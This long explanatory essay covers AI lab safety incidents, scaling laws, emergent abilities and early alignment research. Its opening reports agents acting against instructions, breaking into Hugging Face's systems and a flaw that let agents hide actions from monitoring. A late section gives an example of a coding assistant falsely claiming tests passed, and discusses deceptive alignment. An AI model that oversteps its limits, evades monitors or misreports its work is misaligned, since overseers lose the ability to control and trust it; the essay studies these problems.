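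OpenAI's tests had not caught this behaviour. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to keep to its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews a whole series of actions and can stop the model. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. The company judged the ones they missed to be minor and restored limited access.

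OpenAI concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. The episode does support starting with a small, closely watched group, since a wide release straight after the original tests would probably have been worse. It is weaker evidence for the policy as a whole, because OpenAI could also have counted good behaviour as a success, so only a failure that OpenAI could not contain would clearly count against the policy. In one harmless example from the post, the model published a research result on a public website, against its instructions. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but nobody could fully reverse the publication because other people had already seen and used the method.

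More serious failures followed. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and had kept its largest planned training run on hold. The run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

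OpenAI had meanwhile slowed work on Astra, a forthcoming model that was not involved in the break-in but might be able to attack well-defended computer systems by itself. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading lab had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over such a danger. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's most advanced security abilities to a small group of testers first, much as it had started with a private beta in 2020.

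In September a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems and repaired the weaknesses they found.

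These pauses are better evidence of concern for safety than anything OpenAI did in 2020, because they were expensive. OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research, and estimated that monitoring a model's work added about 20% to the computation. The pauses came after the failures, when the company was under pressure to respond.

Altman described the August pause as keeping an old promise to act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In his 2023 essay, he had promised to change OpenAI's deployment plans, whereas the 2026 pauses mostly stopped training. In September 2026, OpenAI promised to slow or stop the development or deployment of systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. By contrast, Anthropic, which had held Claude back in 2022, said in August 2026 that a pause on its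 most capable models would not be necessary if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report.

The incidents changed what the loop needs to be safe. In 2020 OpenAI could limit harm by limiting who used the API, but that gives no protection if a model acts outside its limits during training or testing, before it has any customers. OpenAI can still switch the model off, but only if it notices the behavior in time. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the groups it had repaired every flaw affecting the safeguards on its released products, but they had not checked the repairs.

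In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explained that the company relies heavily on reading the reasoning its models write out as they work, and that this was becoming less dependable as the models improved. He also expected the systems of the next few years to bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude". If he is right, OpenAI will have to learn from each system while the steps between systems stay large and failures become harder to detect.

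## Scaling laws and what they made predictable

A lab that plans to learn from each model before building the next wants to predict what the next one will be like. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave formulas that forecast one property of a language model, its prediction error, from its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. The paper appeared in January 2020, five months before OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI. Amodei guided the project, and the team thanked Christiano, Olah and Sutskever for discussions and comments.

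### What the loss measures

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. Its prediction error, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 10% gives 2.30. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text that the model hasn't seen. A model with an average loss of 2.30 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. No model can reach an average of zero, because the earlier words in a text don't fully determine the next one.

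### The laws of 2020

Kaplan and his co-authors trained models ranging in size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting those that represent the vocabulary and word positions. The training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law in each of model size, dataset size and training compute, provided the other two were not limiting performance.

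| Quantity | Fitted law for the loss | Effect of ten times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | Multiplies the loss by 0.84 | About 9,000-fold |
| Training tokens, D | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | Multiplies it by 0.80 | About 1,500-fold |
| Computation, C | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | Multiplies it by 0.89 | About a million-fold |

The unit of computation is the petaflop/s-day, the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day.

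Under the first law, a model with 150 million parameters has a loss of 2.74, one with 1.5 billion has 2.30, and one with 15 billion would have 1.93. Each tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the loss by 0.84. The reduction in loss shrinks from 0.44 to 0.37, but a developer can use the law to calculate it before paying for the larger model.

A network's size mattered much more than the details of its design. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had little effect on the loss. Design still had some effect, since the LSTM, an older kind of network, matched the transformer on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones.

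Kaplan and colleagues had no good theory of why the laws held, and warned that without one it was "difficult to determine in what circumstances they can be trusted". The first large test came in May 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, extended the trend to about a hundred times as much computation and found only small deviations.

### Images, video and mathematics

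That October, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, found similar laws for images, video, combinations of images and text, and mathematics problems. They trained the same kind of network on each, and added a constant to the formula for the part of the loss that no model could remove. For images of eight by eight pixels, the law was

L(N) = 3.12 + (80/N)^0.24

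This formula gives a loss of 3.22 for a model with a million parameters and 3.18 for one with ten million. The total loss falls by just over 1%, but the part above the floor of 3.12 falls by 42%.

The last small improvements in loss turned out to be useful. When the team retrained models of slightly larger images to classify them, the error rate kept falling smoothly with model size, even where the original loss was close to its floor. In mathematics, models of different sizes with the same training loss did about equally well on problems harder than any they had trained on. Both results suggest that ability often improves as loss falls, although anyone looking only at the total loss for images would have thought progress was nearly over.

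### The Chinchilla correction

A developer with a fixed amount of computation can train a large model on little data or a smaller model on more. The 2020 laws favoured large models because they learned more from each token. GPT-3 and its early competitors followed this approach, and most trained on about 300 billion tokens regardless of their size.

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best split of compute between model size and training data in three ways, and each time found that developers should increase both at nearly the same rate. The table compares the two recommendations.

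| Increase in computation | Kaplan: model size | Kaplan: data | Hoffmann: model size | Hoffmann: data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 5.4-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.2-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 100-fold | 29-fold | 3.5-fold | 10-fold | 10-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 155-fold | 6.5-fold | 32-fold | 32-fold |

Part of the difference came from the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Developers normally lower it during a run. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for all its models, so the loss partway through a run was higher than it would have been if the schedule had ended there. This made training on less data look less effective than it was. Kaplan's team had also used mostly smaller models, and Hoffmann's team found that the trend curved slightly as computation increased.

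To test the new recommendation, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with the same computation as its earlier model Gopher.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 67.6% |

MMLU is a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. Chinchilla's score on it in March 2022 was higher than the 63.4% that a group of forecasters had expected the best model to reach by June 2023.

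Hoffmann and his co-authors kept the smooth form of the law and added a separate term for each input:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and the other two terms are the additional loss from limited model size and limited training text.

The correction also helped with a problem that Kaplan's team had noticed in its results. If data grew as slowly as the team recommended, the law for computation would eventually predict a lower loss than the law for data allowed. The team expected this conflict at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, and thought it was many orders of magnitude away. Training Gopher took about 6,700 petaflop/s-days. If developers instead increase data in proportion to the square root of computation, which is roughly what Hoffmann's team recommended, the loss can fall as C^−0.048 under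 the 2020 law for data, almost as fast as the C^−0.050 in the law for computation.

Chinchilla is therefore good evidence that loss depends smoothly on inputs, but it also shows that a smooth law can mislead developers about how to use those inputs. They had used computation inefficiently for two years, and a better method then produced a large improvement without more computation. In a later essay quoted in Willison's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei described such improvements as ones that "shift the curve", and a forecast made from the old curve would miss them.

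Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only two comparable runs at large scale. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that reconstructed some of their data, disputed the exact estimates from their third method and the reported uncertainty of only about a thousandth either way. The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter accounts only for the cost of training. Developers often exceed it deliberately because a smaller model trained for longer costs less to run.

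### Forecasting GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known forecast made with a scaling law. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI fitted a power law plus a constant to the losses of smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The forecast closely matched GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data.

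OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from a test called HumanEval, using models with up to a thousandth of the computation. It assumed that the average negative logarithm of the success rate would follow a power law. For example, suppose this quantity halves with each tenfold increase in computation, and a small model solves a problem 10% of the time. Models with 10, 100 and 1,000 times the computation should then solve it 32%, 56% and 75% of the time.

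Predicting a large model's success rate from smaller models requires the smaller ones to succeed occasionally, because nobody can extrapolate from a success rate of zero. In its forecasts for GPT-4, OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It reported accurate forecasts for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. The method therefore worked for abilities that small models already had to some degree, but the abilities that most worry safety researchers might be among those that small models lack completely.

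In another test, "hindsight neglect", a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, even if it turned out badly. OpenAI's earlier models had done worse on it as they grew larger, so extrapolating from them would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did very well. OpenAI acknowledged that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict", and said it planned to register forecasts of various abilities before large training runs.

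OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss is impressive because it used no results from the training run. But outsiders couldn't check it fully, since OpenAI did not publish the model's size or the amount of computation used to train it.

### How the laws entered strategy

In January 2020, Kaplan's team wrote that larger models would continue to perform better and that "big models may be more important than big data". That October, Henighan and colleagues wrote that scaling laws had partly motivated the work on GPT-3. They also speculated, with a "perhaps", that many abilities might be "continuously unlocked with increasing scale", which is close to the continuity assumption.

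*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, published by researchers at Anthropic in February 2022, attributed many institutions' decisions to build large models partly to the predictability of scaling laws and partly to the models' economic value. A company is more likely to pay for an expensive training run if it can estimate the result beforehand.

In *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic's founders recall noticing in the mid-2010s that larger systems were consistently smarter, making the idea precise in 2019, and then leading the effort to train GPT-3, "justified in part by these results". Kaplan gave nearly the same account in a statement published on US Senator Chuck Schumer's website, so the two are not independent. Henighan's 2020 paper supports the part about GPT-3. The earlier part rests mostly on recollection, although Sutskever's 2017 forecast shows that at least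 one OpenAI founder already had high hopes for more computation.

Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that in 2017 he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which was not specifically about language models, and that he still held the same view. He remembered that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote it, but OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018, so he may have misremembered one of the dates. The document would be better evidence of what he believed at the time than the interview.

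The founders' claims also became stronger. In 2020, Kaplan's team said researchers still had to investigate whether lower loss would lead to better performance on useful tasks. In *Core Views*, Anthropic wrote that research on scaling laws "demonstrates that more computation leads to general improvements in capabilities". By then, tests of GPT-3 and later models had provided much of the missing evidence, which the laws for loss could not have supplied.

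The scaling laws also supported larger budgets. In *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), an interview published by the investment firm a16z, Amodei said the most expensive models cost about $100 million. He expected some to cost several billion dollars in 2025, perhaps even $10 billion, and predicted a huge increase in capabilities "if the scaling laws continue".

The scaling laws supported the resemblance assumption with evidence that developers could keep improving the same kind of network by making it larger, without new ideas about intelligence. This made prosaic AGI more plausible, but the laws did not identify a loss at which a model would become an AGI, or show that any language model could reach it. The laws were also relevant to the continuity assumption because they described how loss, used as a proxy for capability, changes with inputs.

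The laws also gave labs a reason to increase model size in larger steps. Under the 2020 law, the hundredfold increase in parameters from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would lower the loss by about 30%. A developer that can forecast a large model's loss from very small ones has less need to train the models in between, which it would want if it planned to study each system before building a slightly more capable one.

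### Smooth loss and uneven abilities

Kaplan and his co-authors saw the main weakness in inferring a model's abilities from its loss. They wrote that smooth improvement in loss might hide changes in capability that seem qualitative. They quoted the phrase "more is different" and compared language models to an economy, whose steady overall growth does not show which technologies are behind it.

One reason is that the loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. If a model suddenly learns arithmetic and its loss on those tokens drops from 4 to 0.1, its average loss falls by only about 0.0004. Kaplan's team estimated that the losses of two otherwise identical training runs could differ by about 0.02 by chance. That is 50 times as much, so the new ability would have no visible effect on the loss curve.

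Tests can also turn smooth changes in a model into irregular changes in its score. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty of forecasting multiple-choice scores to the probabilities that models give to wrong answers. A model that gives the right answer 30% and no other answer more than 25% chooses correctly, but a slightly larger model that also gives the right answer 30% chooses incorrectly if it gives one wrong answer 40%. A forecaster would therefore have to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one. By 2022, researchers were already reporting abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in larger models.

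Developers cannot reliably forecast some kinds of behaviour that matter for safety from a model's loss alone. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher, but the two models produced toxic text at about the same rate when given no prompt. Chinchilla did do better on a test of whether models avoid repeating common falsehoods, scoring 43.6% to Gopher's 29.5%, although earlier research had found that larger models did no better than smaller ones.

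Effects on the world are a further step away from loss. No scaling law could have forecast that ChatGPT would attract millions of users.

The laws also don't predict when loss will fall. According to *Core Views*, the computation used for the largest models grows tenfold a year. At that rate, under the 2020 law for computation, loss would fall 11% each year. If computation only doubled each year, loss would fall about 3%. A steady pace of progress therefore requires a steady supply of money, chips and text. Hoffmann's team calculated that a model with a trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens, which is 15 times as many as Chinchilla used, and 221 times as much computation as Gopher.

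### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Researchers still can't fully explain why scaling laws hold. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) calls the reason for the power law unclear and breaks the loss into parts to find which improve predictably. Amodei has said that training on text still brings gains.

The laws of 2020 and 2022 did not cover reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the success rate, R, to a curve with a ceiling:

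R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate before this training, A is the ceiling, C is the computation used, C_mid is the amount needed for half the possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. With a starting rate of 20%, a ceiling of 60% and B equal to 1, a model reaches 40% at C_mid, 56% with ten times as much computation and just under 60% with a hundred times as much. Curves fitted to the early part of training closely matched the final results. But a method that looked better at first could end up worse, so a lab that compared methods only in short runs might choose the worse one.

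*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found a power law for models trained on mathematics problems. The paper fitted the law to models with up to 32 billion parameters and used it to forecast the results of one with 72 billion. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) examined reinforcement learning outside language modelling and found that the best model size and training settings also followed power laws in the amount of computation.

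These results support Amodei's claim on the podcast that reinforcement learning follows the same pattern as training on text. Researchers have published several scaling laws for reinforcement learning, though his interviewer had objected that none was publicly known. They disagree about the shape of the curve, however, and success on mathematics problems is a much narrower measure than loss on text from across the web. When developers add a new kind of training, they need new measurements to forecast its results, and at first they have very few.

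Reasoning models can also perform better after training if they work longer on a problem. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), which studies how best to allocate computation for generating sample answers during reinforcement learning, cites a 2024 paper that found extra computation when answering could help more than extra parameters. A released model's abilities therefore depend partly on how much its users spend. If a lab tests a model at one dollar per question, it has to extrapolate to estimate what a customer could get from it for a thousand dollars per question.

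## Emergent abilities and what scaling laws left unpredicted

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan and Amodei had found scaling laws that predicted a model's loss. By February 2022 they had moved to Anthropic, and that month they and their colleagues published *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, with Deep Ganguli as first author. They now argued that nobody could predict which specific abilities a larger model would have, what people would use it for, or what it would write. Developers would therefore find it hard to foresee the consequences of releasing one.

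Ganguli and colleagues did claim one kind of continuity, which they called "smooth general capability scaling". Loss falls predictably as developers add inputs, and average performance across many tasks tends to improve with it. They added that performance on any single task can't be inferred from this trend, and that seasonal averages are likewise easier to predict than daily weather. They took three examples of sudden improvement from earlier papers.

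| Task | Smaller models | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition (GPT-3) | Under 1% with fewer than 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion | 80% with 175 billion |
| MMLU exam questions, where guessing scores 25% (Gopher) | Under 30% with fewer than 6 billion | 60% with 280 billion |
| Writing programs that solve a given problem (Google models) | 6% with 68 billion | 13% with 138 billion |

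GPT-3's improvement at arithmetic looks sudden partly because OpenAI trained no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Models of intermediate size would probably have shown some of the rise. This explanation works less well for the programming models, whose success rate rose very little as their size grew a hundredfold, then doubled when their size only doubled.

An ability can also go unnoticed because nobody has thought to test for it, even if it grew steadily rather than in a jump. The makers of the game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found that they could get it to discuss any topic. Ganguli's team tested whether language models could predict which people who had been arrested would reoffend, a use the team thought nobody should adopt. The data covered more than 7,000 defendants in a Florida county and included predictions from COMPAS,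 a risk-scoring program. The largest language model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS. When the descriptions mentioned race, the model's rate of false alarms was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92.

Most of the paper's proposals aimed to find such abilities sooner. Governments would pay for computing so that academics could study large models. Developers would have people attack a model before its release (red teaming) and publish what they learned. Researchers would build tools that search for unknown abilities and study how often abrupt jumps occur and whether anything predicts them. In the team's experience, jumps affected "only a minority of tasks" but were not especially rare. The paper also recommended experiments with outside oversight of release decisions. It warned that studies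 of small models may not reveal the harms of large ones, but it did not recommend that developers take smaller steps between models.

### Abilities that appear with scale

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., June 2022) gave the phenomenon its usual name. It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating the smaller models' scores could not have predicted it. The paper plotted scores from earlier papers against the number of arithmetic operations used to train each model. On an emergent task, scores stay near chance until training computation reaches some threshold, then rise well above chance.

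| Ability | First model to show it | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

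The last task, Word in Context, shows how a failure can mislead researchers. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on it. OpenAI's researchers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later succeeded without that change, using about eight times as much training computation as a version that had failed. This supports the resemblance assumption, since more computation was enough where experts had expected to need something different. It also shows that they could not tell from GPT-3's score how close the ability was.

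The model size at which an ability emerges is not fixed. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA, another Google model, did not, although both were more than twice its size. Wei and colleagues thought better training data and differences in design might explain this. Safety rules that apply only above a certain model size could therefore fail to cover a later, smaller model with the same ability.

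### Techniques found after training

Some of the abilities on Wei's list appear only when people use a particular technique. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. On mathematical word problems, this worked better than answering directly only for LaMDA models trained with about 10²³ operations or more. Fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks but made much larger models better at them. Shortly afterwards, another team achieved a similar improvement with an 11-billion-parameter model.

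A developer who tries a new technique on a small model may wrongly conclude that it won't work on a large one. Testing the large model at release can also miss abilities, because the tests measure only what it can do with the methods known at the time. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020, but researchers didn't report until 2022 that a model of its full size could reason step by step without being shown worked examples.

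### Steinhardt's case for thought experiments

Steinhardt had already drawn conclusions for safety research in "More Is Different for AI", a January 2022 series of essays whose title comes from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. In *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, Steinhardt (2022) used "emergence" for any qualitative change that results from an increase in quantity, and "phase transition" only for sharp changes. The sudden nuclear reaction caused by packing enough uranium together is a phase transition. As human populations grew denser, people became free to specialise in work other than farming, but this change was gradual, so it counts only as emergence.

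Most machine-learning researchers predict the future by extending measured trends, an approach Steinhardt called Engineering and mostly shared. He thought it undermined itself as a forecasting method, because trends had kept breaking, and extending that pattern meant expecting more breaks. His earlier examples of such breaks were cheap data storage, which made machine learning practical around 1995, and cheap computation, which did the same for deep networks around 2015. His later examples were GPT-3 in 2020, which learned new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, and "grokking" in 2021, which occurred in some small networks. After 1,000 steps these networks had memorised their training examples but failed almost completely on new ones. After about 100,000 steps their scores on new examples suddenly began to rise, and by a million they were nearly perfect.

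Four examples are weak evidence that breaks are becoming more frequent, particularly when someone chooses them from memory, because recent ones are easier to recall. Steinhardt acknowledged this problem but was willing to bet on more phase transitions. Two of his examples also took many years, so by his own definitions they show emergence but not a jump. Someone tracking the price of storage could have predicted the first one.

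His practical conclusion, which needs less evidence, was that future systems will have failures that don't occur in present ones and that researchers should start preparing for them. In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022) he recommended imagined cases as one way to predict new abilities and their consequences, and in *ML systems will have weird failure modes* (2022) he worked through one such case in detail. He still saw a role for experiments and thought their findings often generalise surprisingly far. His position lies between those of Amodei, who in 2016 wanted problems that researchers could test immediately, and MIRI, which worked mainly on theory.

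### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task requires an answer of L symbols and gives no credit unless all of them are right. If a model gets each symbol right with probability p, and the errors are independent, then

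chance of an exact answer = p^L

The table applies this to answers of ten symbols, with p rising in equal steps.

| Accuracy per symbol | Exact answers | Average number of symbols right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 0.65 | 1.3% | 6.5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 8.0 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 9.5 |

The last step raises exact answers from 11% to 60%, although accuracy per symbol improves no more than in each earlier step. A small test makes the change look even more sudden. On a test of 100 questions, the model in the first row has a 91% chance of getting every one wrong, and researchers would probably conclude that it lacked the ability completely. Schaeffer and his co-authors acknowledged that errors are not really independent, but they thought the formula reproduced the shape of the published curves.

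"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored. It used four sizes of GPT-3 on multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. Performance jumped at larger sizes when only exact answers counted, but improved smoothly when the same outputs were scored by the number of symbols that needed correcting. With many more test questions, even the smallest models gave exact answers more often than chance.

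Next they examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests on which many of the claimed emergent abilities had been found. More than 92% of the cases on an existing list used one of two scoring rules. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other gave a point if the model assigned the right option the highest probability. For tasks on which LaMDA had shown a jump under the second rule, the team switched to a score based on the probabilities themselves, and the jumps disappeared. The team also created jumps where nobody had reported any, by giving small image classifiers credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly. Classifiers that had improved gradually then seemed to gain an ability suddenly.

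This is good evidence that scoring rules produce some of the jumps, but weaker evidence that anyone could have forecast them, because the team chose its smoother measures after seeing the results, and four model sizes leave large gaps in a curve. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly left open the possibility that large language models have emergent abilities. They had no access to Gopher, Chinchilla or PaLM, which supplied several of Wei's examples. An article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, nevertheless described the findings under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable", a broader conclusion than a study of arithmetic and existing benchmarks can support.

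### What survives the change of measure

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied that the strict measure is often the one that matters. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. He agreed that a smoother measure would be very valuable if it let researchers predict the strict one, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University told Quanta Magazine (2024) that Schaeffer's team had not explained how to predict which measures would show abrupt improvement, or when, so she considered the abilities "still unpredictable".

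Both measures are useful for safety. Suppose an attack on a computer system has ten parts, all of which must work. The developer needs to know how often a model completes the whole attack, since that determines the danger. But if the developer counts only complete attacks, it might see almost none until the model just before the dangerous one, whereas counting the parts that work would show steady progress much earlier. The developer gets this warning only if it has thought of the attack and built a test for it.

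Wei also argued that some jumps remain under smoother measures. When models convert the International Phonetic Alphabet into ordinary spelling, even their loss on the task bends sharply at a certain size. On other tasks, several measures that give partial credit all rise at the same threshold. He also pointed to scores that fall over several model sizes before rising, as happened with the hindsight-neglect test for GPT-4. The formula for exact answers, p^L, can't explain such a fall, because it always rises when p does.

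*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provided more evidence for real thresholds. It compared models that had the same design and training text but differed in size and in how much of the text they had learned from. Models with the same loss did equally well on a range of tasks, whatever their size. On certain tasks, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a particular value, even when performance was scored on a continuous measure. A lab that knew this value could use a scaling law to estimate when its next model would reach it. But results from models with higher losses don't reveal the value, so a lab can learn it only after some model has crossed the threshold.

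### Forecasting specific abilities

Since then, researchers have tried to build the forecasts that Wei found missing. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes several attempts. One method, PassUntil, has a model try each problem repeatedly until it succeeds. It can measure success rates far too small for an ordinary test to detect, so researchers can extrapolate from small models that would otherwise score zero. Another method uses the loss on one collection of text to predict the loss on another, and has worked for models with up to about twenty times as much training computation as those used to fit the prediction. A forecast over that range would help with many new models, but the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was much larger.

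Many forecasters predict a model's loss, then use the loss to predict its score on a test. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) instead predicts scores directly from training computation, to avoid errors that the intermediate step can introduce. It also treats each side of the earlier dispute as partly right, since an apparent jump may come from a threshold in the scoring or from a real break in the trend.

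Model performance is easier to forecast in controlled experiments than in practice. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that accuracy often follows a simple power law when researchers control how they train their models. The pattern frequently breaks down across models from different developers, because tests are noisy and training methods vary. Further training after the main run can also bring out latent abilities, so two models with similar computation may perform very differently. The paper therefore estimates the upper limit of what models with a given amount of computation achieve, rather than a typical score. A safety team would usually want the upper limit too, because it needs to know what a model could do for a user who got the most out of it.

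Forecasting specific abilities has become more feasible than it was in 2022, though it remains less reliable than forecasting loss. All these methods require an existing test, so they can't be used to identify abilities that nobody has written a test for. Anthropic's experiment with criminal records was meant to illustrate this problem.

### Which kind of continuity is in doubt

The dispute over emergence is mainly about how single abilities change with inputs, whereas the continuity assumption concerns general capability. Suppose a test covers 100 abilities. Each goes from absent to perfect at its own threshold, and the thresholds are spread evenly over five tenfold increases in computation. The average score then rises by 20 points with every tenfold increase, and the curve looks smooth. A developer about to use ten times as much computation can predict that 20 new abilities will appear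 without knowing what any of them will be. Anthropic's two claims are therefore compatible, and a plan to learn from each model before building the next can fail for a particular dangerous ability even if the continuity assumption is true.

The average stays smooth only if the thresholds are spread out. MMLU averages scores from 57 subjects, yet Gopher's average rose from near chance to 60%. One possible reason is that every subject uses the same multiple-choice format, so a model that can't handle the format fails in all of them. Chain-of-thought prompting also began to help with several kinds of reasoning at similar model sizes, between 62 and 68 billion parameters. Both cases show that abilities can arrive together when they depend on a common skill, though neither is close to a jump in everything a model can do. The threshold that Shah and colleagues considered possible but unlikely would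 be a much larger effect of this kind.

These studies provide little evidence about progress over calendar time, because their curves plot scores against size or computation rather than dates. The prompting techniques are the exception because they made existing models more capable without further training. A model's abilities at release may therefore be a poor guide to its abilities two years later.

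If Schaeffer and his co-authors are right about scoring, a model's underlying ability improves without a jump, but its usefulness to anyone who needs the whole answer right still jumps. Such a jump would leave people little time to adapt, and OpenAI adopted iterative deployment partly to give them that time.

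## Alignment research on language models at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, 2021 to 2022

Alignment researchers have good reason to study the largest models they can get, because larger models often gain abilities that smaller ones showed no sign of. From 2021, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all concentrated on large language models. They treated these models as precursors to the systems that worried them, tried to make them behave well, and expected at least some of the lessons to apply later.

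### Why language models

Earlier safety research had mostly imagined agents that act in the physical world, such as the cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. DeepMind's *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) considered agents that can only produce text. It suggested that models like GPT-3 were improving so quickly that capable language agents might arrive sooner than people had thought, and that companies can usually deploy software faster than physical products. An agent limited to text also seemed easier to control, although it might persuade someone to give it more freedom. The forecast held up well, since the leading systems of 2026 grew out of language models. Many of these systems are no longer limited to text, however, and now run programs and use the internet.

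Kenton and colleagues adapted a definition of deception from the study of animal signals so that researchers could apply it without deciding whether an AI system has intentions. An agent deceives a person if the person reacts to something the agent wrote or withheld, the reaction benefits the agent and would be appropriate if some claim were true, and the claim is false. The benefit can be a higher reward. Suppose a coding assistant trained to earn high ratings never runs a program's tests but tells the user that the program passed them all, and the user gives it top marks. The assistant has deceived the user. If it had wrongly reported that the program failed and received a low rating, it would only have made an error.

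They also discussed deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training as a means to a goal of its own. They thought alignment might get harder as agents became stronger, because people would have less opportunity to correct them. Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling might help, but researchers had tested them only in toy settings.

### Anthropic's comparison across sizes

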